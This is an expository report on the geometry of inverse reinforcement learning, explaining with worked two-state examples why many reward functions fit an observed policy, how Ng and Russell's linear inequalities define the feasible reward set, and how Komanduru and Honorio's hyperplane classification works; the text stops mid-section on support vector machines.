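# The geometry of inverse reinforcement learning: which reward functions fit an observed policy, and what about them can be identified

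## The inverse problem and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and an optimal agent collects as much reward over time as it can. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and a computer searches for good behaviour.

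People want the reward because it should carry over to situations where nobody has observed the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on the problem in economics and machine learning, with a large example from each. Economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars under Denmark's very high tax on new ones, then computed the effects of other tax rates, although Denmark had hardly ever varied the tax. Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

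Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows that behaviour perfectly. The environment and the observed behaviour fix the shape of the set of these functions, and that shape determines how much anyone can learn about the reward.

### The forward problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has five parts:

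- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1;
- a reward function r(s, a).

The first four parts, without the reward, make up the *environment*. Both sets are finite here.

The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, so a reward t steps from now is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

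A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A deterministic policy gives a single action in each state. Three quantities measure how good a policy π is. Its *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Its *Q-function* is the expected discounted reward of an agent that first takes action a, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on:

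Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive if departing from the policy once to take that action would raise the expected return and negative if it would lower it.

A policy is *optimal* if its value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. The forward problem is to find an optimal policy, given the environment and the reward. Howard's policy iteration of 1960, which Rawat and Rust describe, solves a system of linear equations for the value of the current policy, then switches to the best action in every state where some action has a positive advantage. It repeats these steps until no action in any state has a positive advantage, at which point the policy is optimal. At least one deterministic policy is always optimal (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability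 in inverse reinforcement learning*). Several policies can be optimal, but they all have the same value function.

Some authors further restrict the reward to be *state-only*, meaning that r(s, a) depends on the state s but not on the action a.

### An environment with two states

A small example environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "go to 1" and "go to 2". Both actions always succeed from either state, and the discount factor is 0.9. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 1, always go to 2, always switch states, and always stay in the current state.

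Suppose a state-only reward gives 1 for each step the agent takes from state 2 and 0 for each step from state 1. An agent that always goes to 2 has a return of 10 if it starts in state 2, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it starts in state 1, because its first step gives no reward. Going to state 1 once and then always to 2 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from state 1 and 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 from state 2. Its advantage is −0.9 in both states, so "always go to 2" is optimal. The table compares this reward with one that gives the same amount c for every step.

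| Policy | Value from state 1, if state 2 pays 1 | Value from state 2, if state 2 pays 1 | Value from either state, if every step pays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 1 | 10c |
| Always go to 2 | 9 | 10 | 10c |
| Alternate | 4.74 | 5.26 | 10c |
| Stay put | 0 | 10 | 10c |

The last column shows the simplest obstacle to the inverse problem. Under a constant reward c, every policy receives c at every step, so all four policies are optimal, and so is any randomised mixture of them.

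### The question turned round

Control engineers asked the inverse question decades before machine-learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, looked for the criterion or criteria that lead to that policy, and gave methods for some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, the engineering term for a policy, and sought the full set of criteria that fit it, "all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". He solved this problem completely for a narrow class of linear systems with a single control variable, a linear control law and quadratic losses.

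Russell (1998) introduced the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao and colleagues credit him with the remark that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and treated it as the key issue. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed".

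Constant rewards are enough to show that a policy does not determine a unique reward function. Suppose an observer knows the two-state environment exactly and knows that the expert, the agent being observed, always goes to state 2. The reward that assigns 1 to state 2 explains this policy, but so does every constant reward, such as 5, 0 or −3, so infinitely many rewards fit. The same constants fit an expert who always goes to state 1, so an observer cannot use them to tell the two experts apart.

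Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem, because adding c to every entry of any other reward raises the value of every policy by 10c and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 has the same optimal policy as a reward of 6 in state 2 and 5 in state 1. In any environment, adding c raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ).

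A cruder counting argument also shows that infinitely many rewards must share an optimal policy. A reward in this environment consists of four numbers that can vary continuously, one for each state-action pair. There are only four deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given reward. Rawat and Rust ask, more generally, whether one can invert the map from the reward, transition probabilities and discount factor to the policy, but this is impossible without further restrictions.

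Still, not every reward fits. Cao and colleagues mention a recipe that gives any positive reward to the expert's action in each state and zero to every other action. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, because the expert then earns the highest available reward at every step, but it can fail if the rewards differ. Suppose the expert always stays put, and staying earns 1 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in state 1 forever is worth 10, while moving to state 2 for no immediate reward and then staying there is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so an optimal agent would leave state 1 at once. Whether a reward fits depends on all the states together, through the transition probabilities, and the linear inequalities that Ng and Russell published in 2000 express that dependence.

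The reward is still not unique for the *entropy-regularised* expert that Cao and colleagues study, who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for randomness in its actions. Such an expert takes every action with positive probability. Under a constant reward it would choose all actions equally often, so constant rewards no longer fit every policy. But adding a constant to its reward leaves its policy unchanged, so infinitely many rewards still fit the same policy.

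### Rewards as points in space

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the assumed model of behaviour predicts the expert's policy. By default, these are the rewards under which the policy is optimal. We can describe the set's shape by writing each reward in the two-state environment as a list of four numbers: r(1, go to 1), r(1, go to 2), r(2, go to 1), r(2, go to 2). Each reward is then a point in four-dimensional space, with the zero reward at the origin. State-only rewards, whose first two numbers agree and whose last two agree, form a plane in that space. The pictures below use two and three dimensions, but the definitions hold in any number.

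A *hyperplane through the origin* is the set of all points r that satisfy w · r = 0, where w is a fixed list of weights, not all zero, and w · r is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and r. In two dimensions it is a straight line, and in three dimensions it is a flat plane. A *half-space* is the set of all r with w · r ≥ 0, which consists of the hyperplane and everything on one side of it.

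The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If the points are pins in a board, a rubber band stretched around them encloses their convex hull.

A *cone* is a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. The beam of a torch held at the origin is one example. A *polyhedral cone* is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, so its sides are flat. The corner of a room, where the floor meets two walls, would be a polyhedral cone if the floor and walls went on forever.

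The *lineality space* of a cone is the set of directions in which one can move both forwards and backwards without limit and stay in the cone. For the corner of a room, it contains only the zero vector, because reversing any path away from the corner leads through a wall or the floor. If the floor is removed and the two walls extend downwards without end, the lineality space is the vertical line where the walls meet. For a half-space, it is the whole boundary plane.

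Much of the shape of the feasible reward set follows from the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Tripling the reward triples the value of every policy, so if the expert's policy is optimal under r, it is also optimal under 3r. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward. The set is therefore a cone. If the policy is optimal under both r and r′, it is also optimal under their sum, because it does at least as well as any other policy under each. The cone is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the line of constant rewards lies in the lineality space. A similar pattern appears in the control of linear systems in continuous time. In *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), zero and every positive multiple of the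 true weights solve the equations for the unknown weights.

### What "algorithm-independent" means

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers use "IRL" for both a problem and a class of methods. This report keeps the two separate. A property is *algorithm-independent* if it follows only from the environment, the expert's policy and the assumed model of behaviour. For example, if the expert is optimal, the feasible reward set is a convex cone containing the constant rewards.

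Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* why no method can get around such properties. If two rewards lead to the same policy in the same environment, they produce data with the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them. More data do help an observer estimate the policy, which can be done by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. This estimate converges to the true policy if the expert keeps returning to every state. Even when the policy is known exactly, the reward could still be any member of the feasible reward set.

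A program that outputs a single reward must choose it from the set by some rule, and that rule comes from the method rather than the observed policy. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Suppose the expert always goes to state 2, and one program returns a reward of 1 in state 2 while another returns a reward of 5 at every step. Most people would prefer the first answer, but the expert's behaviour doesn't support that preference, because it is optimal under both rewards.

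The choice between these rewards matters once the environment changes. Suppose the expert loses 0.1 in reward each time it goes to state 2 or stays there. If the first reward is right, the expert behaves as before, because going to 2 is still worth more than waiting in state 1 (8 against 7.2), and staying in 2 is still worth more than leaving (9 against 8.2). If the second is right, the two actions were equally good before the change, so the expert now always goes to 1. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which warned that patterns in past behaviour can break down when economic policy changes. They argue that predicting behaviour in a changed environment may require the reward the agent actually faces, not just one that fits the observed policy.

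Assumptions about the reward are not part of a method in this sense, even when a programmer writes them into the code. Allowing only state-only rewards replaces the feasible reward set with its slice in the plane of state-only rewards. The environment and the policy determine the shape of that slice too. Constant rewards are state-only, so the slice contains all of them and the reward is still not unique.

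## The linear inequalities of 2000

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* opens by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. It starts with the simplest case, in which there are finitely many states, the environment and policy are fully known, and the reward depends only on the state. In this case, the feasible reward set is the set of solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities determined by the environment and the policy.

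### From optimality to inequalities

Suppose there are n states and k actions. A state-only reward is a list R of n numbers. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Its row P(i) gives the probability of landing in each state after the expert's action in state i. For any other action a, let P_a(i) be the corresponding row.

1. **Solve for the value.** The expert's value in state i is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. For all states together, V = R + γPV, or (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Rawat and Rust explain that this system has exactly one solution, because each row of P is a probability distribution and γ is below 1. The solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

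2. **Compare actions.** In state i the expert's action has Q-value R(i) + γP(i)·V, and action a has Q-value R(i) + γP_a(i)·V. The reward R(i) is the same in both because it does not depend on the action, so it cancels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, arrives at the condition P(i)·V ≥ P_a(i)·V: on average, the expert's action must lead to next states at least as valuable as those that a leads to.

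3. **Substitute.** Replacing V with the solution from step 1 gives

(P(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write F_ai for the list of n numbers that multiplies R here:

F_ai = (P(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP)⁻¹, so the condition is F_ai · R ≥ 0.

Step 2 divides by γ, so γ must be positive. If γ were 0, the agent would care only about the reward of its current state, which no action can change, so every reward would fit every policy.

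The inequalities are necessary and sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal. The advantage of action a in state i is −γ(F_ai · R). If every inequality holds, no action has a positive advantage, so Howard's policy iteration would stop at the expert's policy, which is therefore optimal. If the inequality for action a in state i fails, the expert could raise its return by switching to a in that state.

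The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces the theorem in its original form, where the expert takes action a₁ in every state. This loses no generality, since we can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is a₁.

With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state and each action the expert does not take there. For 25 states and four actions, that is 75 inequalities. Checking the expert's policy against every other deterministic policy would take 4²⁵ − 1, or about 10¹⁵, comparisons.

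### What the coefficients measure

The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, where the term γᵗPᵗ gives the probability of being in each state after t steps, discounted by γᵗ. The matrix's entry in row i and column j is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i and follows the expert's policy.

Suppose the expert is in state i and can either take its usual action or take action a once and then return to its policy. The j-th entry of F_ai is the number of discounted visits to state j after the usual action minus the number after action a, counting from the next step. The inequality holds when these differences, each multiplied by the reward in its state, sum to at least zero.

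An agent visits one state per step, so its discounted visits always total 1/(1 − γ). Taking action a instead can move visits from some states to others but cannot change the total, so the entries of every F_ai add up to zero. This means every F_ai is orthogonal to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). Adding a constant c to every entry of R changes F_ai · R by c times the sum of the entries of F_ai, which is zero. The line of constant rewards therefore lies in the boundary of every half-space.

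### The example in two dimensions

In the two-state environment, suppose again that the expert always goes to state 2. Both rows of P are (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits are:

| Starting state | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |

The only alternative in either state is "go to 1", whose row is (1, 0). The difference between the rows is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying by the table subtracts its first row from its second, which gives F = (0 − 1, 10 − 9) = (−1, 1) in both states. The two inequalities are therefore the same:

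R(2) − R(1) ≥ 0.

With R(1) on the horizontal axis and R(2) on the vertical axis, the feasible reward set is the half-plane on and above the diagonal R(1) = R(2). The reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 lies inside it. For that reward F · R = 1, so "go to 1" has an advantage of −0.9, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

F is (−1, 1) for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. An expert that deviates once spends the next step in state 1 instead of state 2, then goes to state 2, where it would have been anyway. The deviation therefore changes only one visit, which is undiscounted because F counts from the next step.

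### The shape of the set

The inequalities make the feasible reward set a polyhedral cone with at most n(k − 1) sides, and the F_ai give the directions of those sides. Because the inequalities allow equality, the cone is closed (it includes its boundary). On the boundary, some other action is as good as the expert's.

The zero reward still satisfies every inequality. A natural remedy is to require that the expert's policy be the *only* optimal one, which turns each ≥ into > and excludes all constant rewards, including zero. This helps little because, as Vaidyanath relays in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper, rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain. In the example, a reward of 0.001 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 makes "always go to 2" the unique optimal policy, and so does a reward a million times smaller.

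Some of the n(k − 1) inequalities may not constrain the reward. If action a has the same transition probabilities in state i as the expert's action, then F_ai is a list of zeros and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Komanduru and Honorio assume that this never happens, but it is common in practice. For example, a robot in a corner stays where it is whichever of the two walls it pushes against.

An observer can sometimes also add rewards other than constants without affecting whether the observed policy is optimal. This happens if the example has a third state that the agent can never enter and from which every action leads to state 2. The agent visits this state once if it starts there and never otherwise, whatever it does. The third entry of every F_ai is therefore zero, and R(3) can take any value. The feasible reward set is then three-dimensional, and its lineality space is a plane instead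 of a line.

### Choosing one reward by linear programming

A linear program is a problem in which one maximises a linear function of some variables subject to linear inequalities, and computers solve very large ones quickly. Since the feasible reward set already consists of linear inequalities, Ng and Russell needed only a linear measure of which reward in it is best. They proposed two criteria. A good reward should make the expert's action clearly better than the next-best action in each state, and it should be small, with few non-zero entries. In Komanduru and Honorio's notation, the program is:

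maximise Σᵢ minₐ (F_ai · R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai · R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a that the expert does not take there, and |R(i)| ≤ R_max for every state i.

The term minₐ (F_ai · R) is the gap in value between the expert's action and the best other action in state i, up to the factor γ. The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ sets the weight of its penalty. The bound R_max is needed because the gaps and the penalty both grow in proportion to the reward, so without it, multiplying any reward with a positive score by ten would also multiply its score by ten.

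The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard technique replaces them with new variables and linear constraints. Each state i gets a variable tᵢ that must be no larger than any F_ai · R, and a variable uᵢ that must be at least R(i) and at least −R(i). Maximising Σtᵢ − λΣuᵢ then raises each tᵢ to the minimum and lowers each uᵢ to the absolute value.

In the example, the gap is R(2) − R(1) in both states, so the objective is 2(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). The table lists the objective's value for several feasible rewards, with R_max = 1.

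| Reward (R(1), R(2)) | Sum of gaps | L1 norm | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When R(1) ≤ 0 ≤ R(2), the L1 norm equals the gap R(2) − R(1), and the objective simplifies to (2 − λ)(R(2) − R(1)). If λ is below 2, the best reward is the corner (−1, 1), where the gap is as large as the bounds allow. If λ is above 2, every non-zero reward scores below zero and the program returns the zero reward. At λ = 2, every reward with R(1) ≤ 0 ≤ R(2) gives the same objective value.

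This sudden switch is general. Vaidyanath reports Ng and Russell's observation that the solution is R = 0 when λ is above a threshold λ₀ and stays well away from zero when λ is below it, and that a value just below λ₀ is a good choice. The switch occurs because doubling R doubles both terms of the objective. If the sum of gaps exceeds the penalty for some reward in the feasible set, scaling that reward up improves the objective until one of its entries reaches R_max. If no reward meets this condition, R = 0 is optimal. The threshold λ₀ is thus the largest ratio of the sum of gaps to the L1 norm among non-zero rewards in the set. In the example it is 2, and tuning λ below it makes no difference, since λ = 0 and λ = 1.99 both return (−1, 1).

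If the expert's real reward is (0, 1), the program has instead returned twice that reward minus 1. The size of the answer comes from R_max, which the programmer chose. Its level comes from the L1 penalty and the bounds, because a constant shift leaves every gap unchanged but changes both the norm and the distance to the bounds. With only two states, the non-constant rewards in the half-plane differ from one another only in size and level. With more states, the cone usually contains rewards that differ in other ways, and the two criteria then determine, for instance, which of several states has the highest reward.

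### The grid-world test

Ng and Russell tested the program on a five-by-five grid. The agent started in the lower-left corner and earned a reward of 1 in the upper-right corner, which it could not leave. It could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time it moved in a random direction instead. They gave the program an optimal policy and the transition probabilities but not the reward, then compared the reward it recovered with the original.

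Of the 75 inequalities, the three for the goal square hold for any reward, because every action there has the same effect. The other 72 still leave a large set of feasible rewards, so the estimated reward depends heavily on λ. The Gradient, which reprints the plots, notes that this estimate becomes simpler as λ rises.

The grid is a favourable test for these criteria. Ng and Russell chose the L1 penalty to favour rewards that are zero in most states, and the real reward was non-zero in only one. The penalty also tends to select the correct constant offset here, because shifting a reward by a constant makes its L1 norm smallest when the median is zero, and 24 of the 25 squares have zero reward. A reward spread over many squares would have the same kind of feasible set, but the program would be less likely to select it. The test therefore shows that the criteria can recover a sparse reward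 from a complete and exact policy, but not how often real rewards are sparse.

### Large state spaces and sampled behaviour

Two further algorithms in the same paper loosen the assumptions. For very large or infinite state spaces, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a car's speed, so that R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). The value of a policy is then linear in the weights α, so each comparison between actions still restricts the weights to a half-space of d-dimensional space. There can be infinitely many of these constraints, and the algorithm imposes only those for a large sample of states. It therefore keeps all the weights that satisfy every constraint, but may also admit others.

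The features may also be too crude to express any reward under which the expert is optimal, apart from useless ones such as zero. The algorithm therefore doesn't require the inequalities to hold. It chooses the reward with the largest sum of gaps, counting negative gaps double, so it can still choose a reward under which the expert makes some mistakes.

The remaining algorithm is for an observer who has only a simulator and recorded trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. It starts with one random policy and looks for weights under which the expert's return from a fixed starting state exceeds that policy's return by as much as possible. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals and repeats. Each rival limits the weights to a half-space, so the region where the expert does at least as well as every rival shrinks as the list grows. In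 the two-state example, a single rival is enough. From state 1, the expert that always goes to 2 earns R(1) + 9R(2), and a rival that always goes to 1 earns 10R(1). The difference is 9(R(2) − R(1)), which gives the whole half-plane R(2) ≥ R(1).

### When the policy is incomplete or noisy

Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list two practical objections to the linear program: observers usually see traces of behaviour instead of a whole policy, and the expert may not be optimal. Ng and Russell had anticipated part of this. According to Mittal (2023), the questions they left open included noise in the observed actions and environments that the agent can only partly observe. Either problem changes the feasible reward set.

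Suppose an observer has not seen what the expert does in some states. The corresponding rows of P are then unknown, and so are the values of any states that lead there. The observer can fill in the missing actions in every possible way, compute the cone for each completed policy, and keep every reward that lies in at least one of these cones. With m unobserved states and k actions, there are kᵐ cones to combine.

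In the two-state example, suppose the observer sees the expert go from state 1 to state 2 but never sees what it does in state 2. If the expert stays there, its policy is "always go to 2", and the rewards that fit form the half-plane R(2) ≥ R(1). If it goes back, its policy is "alternate", which is optimal only when both states are equally valuable, so only constant rewards fit. The half-plane includes the constant rewards, so seeing only the move from 1 to 2 leaves the same set of possible rewards as also seeing the expert stay in 2.

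In larger environments, the set of rewards that fit may not be convex if some actions are unobserved. Suppose a shopper walks to a street with a bakery and a butcher instead of a street with a café, and nobody sees which shop she enters. Let the café be worth 1 to her. Her walk fits a reward of 1.5 for the bakery and 0 for the butcher, and it also fits the reverse. The average of these two rewards does not fit, because it gives the bakery and the butcher 0.75 each, and she would have done better at the café.

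Noise raises a different problem. Suppose the expert in the two-state example goes to state 2 nine times out of ten, from either state, and otherwise goes to 1. The feasible reward set depends on why it goes to 1:

- If the observer treats the randomised policy as exactly optimal, both actions must be equally good, so R(1) = R(2) and only constant rewards remain.
- If the expert always intends to go to 2 and slips at a fixed rate whatever the cost, the set is the half-plane R(2) ≥ R(1) again.
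- If slips become rarer as they become more costly, according to a formula the observer knows, the slip rate reveals the size of the gap between the two actions. The set is then a single line, parallel to the line of constants and some distance above it.

The recorded behaviour is the same in all three cases, so more observations of the same kind would not help the observer choose between them.

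## The hyperplane classification of 2019 and the data a valid reward needs

The inequalities of 2000 assume that the transition probabilities are known. An observer usually has to estimate them by recording which states follow which actions, and a reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities may violate the true ones. According to Komanduru and Honorio, no earlier method guaranteed against this. To provide a guarantee, they first described the inequalities geometrically, which shows which problems can be solved with a finite amount of data.

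### A reward as a hyperplane

In the previous section each reward was a point, and each list F_ai marked out a half-space of rewards. Komanduru and Honorio instead plot each F_ai as a point in n-dimensional space, with one point for each state i and each action a that the expert does not take there. A non-zero reward R then corresponds to the hyperplane R · x = 0, which is perpendicular to R. The condition F_ai · R ≥ 0 means that the point F_ai lies on this hyperplane or on the side that R points towards.

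In the two-state environment, an expert that always goes to state 2 produces the point (−1, 1) twice, once for each state. The reward (0, 1) corresponds to the horizontal axis and points upwards. The point is above that axis, so the reward fits. The reward (1, 0) corresponds to the vertical axis and points right. The point is to the left of that axis, so this reward does not fit.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper turns the picture into a criterion. Some non-zero reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if there is a hyperplane through the origin with every F_ai on one side of it or on the hyperplane itself. The proof has two short parts:

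1. Suppose a non-zero reward R makes the policy optimal. Then F_ai · R ≥ 0 for every point, so the hyperplane perpendicular to R has all the points on one side.
2. Suppose the hyperplane w · x = 0 has all the points on one side. Then w · F_ai is either at least zero for every point or at most zero for every point. Take R = w in the first case and R = −w in the second. Either way F_ai · R ≥ 0 for every point, and these inequalities are sufficient for optimality.

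The same argument works with strict inequalities. If every point lies strictly on one side of some hyperplane, the corresponding reward makes the expert's policy the only optimal one.

### Three positions of the origin

If the points F_ai surround the origin, no hyperplane through the origin has all of them on one side. Komanduru and Honorio therefore sort all problems with finitely many states and actions by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of these points, assuming that no F_ai is zero.

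- **Regime 1.** The origin is in the interior of the convex hull. No hyperplane through the origin has all the points on one side, so no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- **Regime 2.** The origin is on the boundary of the convex hull. At least one hyperplane works, but every such hyperplane passes through at least one of the points. Some non-zero rewards fit, and under each of them another action is as good as the expert's in at least one state.
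- **Regime 3.** The origin is outside the convex hull. Infinitely many hyperplanes work, and some of them leave every point strictly on one side, so some rewards make the expert's policy the only optimal one.

The environment and the policy determine the regime, so a different algorithm cannot change it. In Regime 2, for example, no method can find a reward that makes the expert's policy uniquely optimal, because no such reward exists.

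### Constant rewards and the empty regime

Regime 1 cannot occur if the reward can be any function of the state. The previous section showed that the entries of every F_ai sum to zero, so all the points lie in the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. This hyperplane passes through the origin, is perpendicular to the constant rewards, and satisfies the condition in Theorem 3.1 for every environment and every policy. The theorem is correct, but both of its statements are always true, so it never rules out a policy. The convex hull also lies in this hyperplane, so it has no interior in n-dimensional space.

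Komanduru and Honorio do not draw this consequence in their 2019 paper, and none of the four accompanying reviews mentions it. The correction below is therefore not theirs, but anyone can check it by adding up the entries of F_ai.

The correction is to look for the origin within H, the flat (n − 1)-dimensional space of lists that sum to zero. The convex hull can have an interior in H, and there are again three cases.

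| Position of the origin within H | Rewards that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the convex hull | Constant rewards only | Two states, expert alternates |
| On the boundary of the hull | Constant rewards and some others, always with ties | Three states, described below |
| Outside the hull | Infinitely many, some of which make the policy uniquely optimal | Two states, expert always goes to 2 |

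The "alternate" policy in the two-state environment is an example of the first case. The expert always moves to the other state, and the discounted visit counts give the point (−1, 1)/1.9 for state 1 and (1, −1)/1.9 for state 2. The two inequalities are R(2) ≥ R(1) and R(1) ≥ R(2), so only constant rewards fit. The convex hull of the two points is the segment between them, and the origin is its midpoint. In the plane, every point of this segment is a boundary point, so the 2019 classification puts the problem in Regime 2. But the origin is in the segment's interior relative to H, the diagonal line that contains the segment.

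The same reasoning holds in general. Any non-constant reward is the sum of a constant and a non-zero list r in H, and the constant does not affect F_ai · R. If the points surround the origin within H, at least one of them lies on the side opposite to r, so its inequality fails.

The boundary case needs at least three states. Suppose there are three states and three actions, "go to 1", "go to 2" and "go to 3", and the expert goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 1. An expert that goes from 1 to 2 must find state 2 at least as valuable as state 1, and going from 2 to 1 requires the reverse. The two states must therefore pay the same reward, and state 3 must pay no more than they do:

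R(1) = R(2) ≥ R(3).

The reward (1, 1, 0) fits and is not constant. But no reward can make this policy uniquely optimal, because staying in state 1 is always as good as leaving it for state 2. The origin is halfway between two of the points F_ai, (−1, 1, 0)/1.9 and (1, −1, 0)/1.9, and all the other points have a negative third entry, so the origin is on an edge of the convex hull.

The 2019 classification puts the inside and boundary cases together in Regime 2, although the boundary case allows nonconstant rewards and the inside case does not. The correction doesn't affect Komanduru and Honorio's guarantees, because they prove them only for the outside case, which is the same in both descriptions.

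Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in n − 1 dimensions. They rotate the space to drop one coordinate, which is possible because the entries of the difference between two rows of transition probabilities sum to zero. They use this to construct examples but do not return to the three regimes.

Fixing the scale of the reward does not exclude constant rewards either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses only nonnegative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward that is equal for every pair.

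Restricting the reward to a few features can exclude constant rewards, and Regime 1 can then occur as Komanduru and Honorio describe it. Suppose the reward in the two-state environment must be a multiple α of a feature that is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. For the "alternate" policy, the two inequalities become α ≥ 0 and −α ≥ 0, so α = 0 and only the zero reward fits.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give a hyperplane test for rewards that are linear in features of the state and action, in problems with a fixed number of steps. In the states the expert visits, they compare the features of the actions it takes with those of the actions it does not take. They conclude that only the zero reward fits if no hyperplane separates the two groups at any step.

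As worded, the test can fail, because an optimal action only has to be at least as good as the other actions in the same state. Suppose the expert makes a single decision, in one of two possible states, and there is a single feature. The feature is 1 for the expert's action and 0.8 for the alternative in one state, and 0.2 and 0 in the other. No threshold separates 1 and 0.2 from 0.8 and 0, yet a weight of 1 on the feature makes the expert's action better in both states. The test gives the right answer when applied to the differences within each state, which are both 0.2 here.

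### A margin for error

Estimates of the transition probabilities move the points F_ai slightly. If a reward satisfies every inequality with room to spare, small movements do no harm. Komanduru and Honorio call a problem *β-strictly separable*, for a number β > 0, if there is a reward R* with

‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F_ai · R* ≥ β for every state i and every action a that the expert does not take there.

The condition on the L1 norm is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every F_ai · R. With this norm fixed, β measures how far the points can be from a hyperplane. The advantage of an action is −γ(F_ai · R), so any single departure from the policy lowers the expert's discounted reward under R* by at least γβ.

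A problem is strictly separable for some β exactly when the origin is outside the convex hull. In the two-state environment with an expert that always goes to state 2, F_ai · R is R(2) − R(1), which cannot exceed 1 when |R(1)| + |R(2)| = 1. The largest possible margin is therefore β = 1, and the reward (0, 1) achieves it.

A referee of Komanduru and Honorio's paper asked how much is lost by considering only the strictly separable case. If the expert is optimal for some state-only reward, very little is lost in one sense. Suppose no two actions in the same state have the same transition probabilities. Then two actions can tie for best in some state only if the reward lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes. With probability one, a reward drawn from a continuous distribution lies on none of them, so its optimal policy is unique and therefore strictly separable.

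But people often write rewards that produce ties, such as 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere on a symmetric grid. Policies that no one chose for their optimality can also fail the condition, as "alternate" and "stay put" both do in the two-state environment. Strict separability alone sets no lower limit on β, which determines how much data the observer needs.

The condition also fails if two actions have the same effect, as on the goal square of Ng and Russell's grid, because F_ai is then zero. The observer can drop such an inequality if the transition probabilities are exact, but this is harder with estimates. If two actions lead to the same random mixture of next states, their estimated probabilities will usually differ by chance, so the estimated F_ai will be small but non-zero and impose a meaningless constraint.

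### The support vector machine

A support vector machine is a method for separating two groups of points with the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. In the one-class version, the second group is just the origin. Komanduru and Honorio use this version with the L1 norm:

minimise ‖R‖₁

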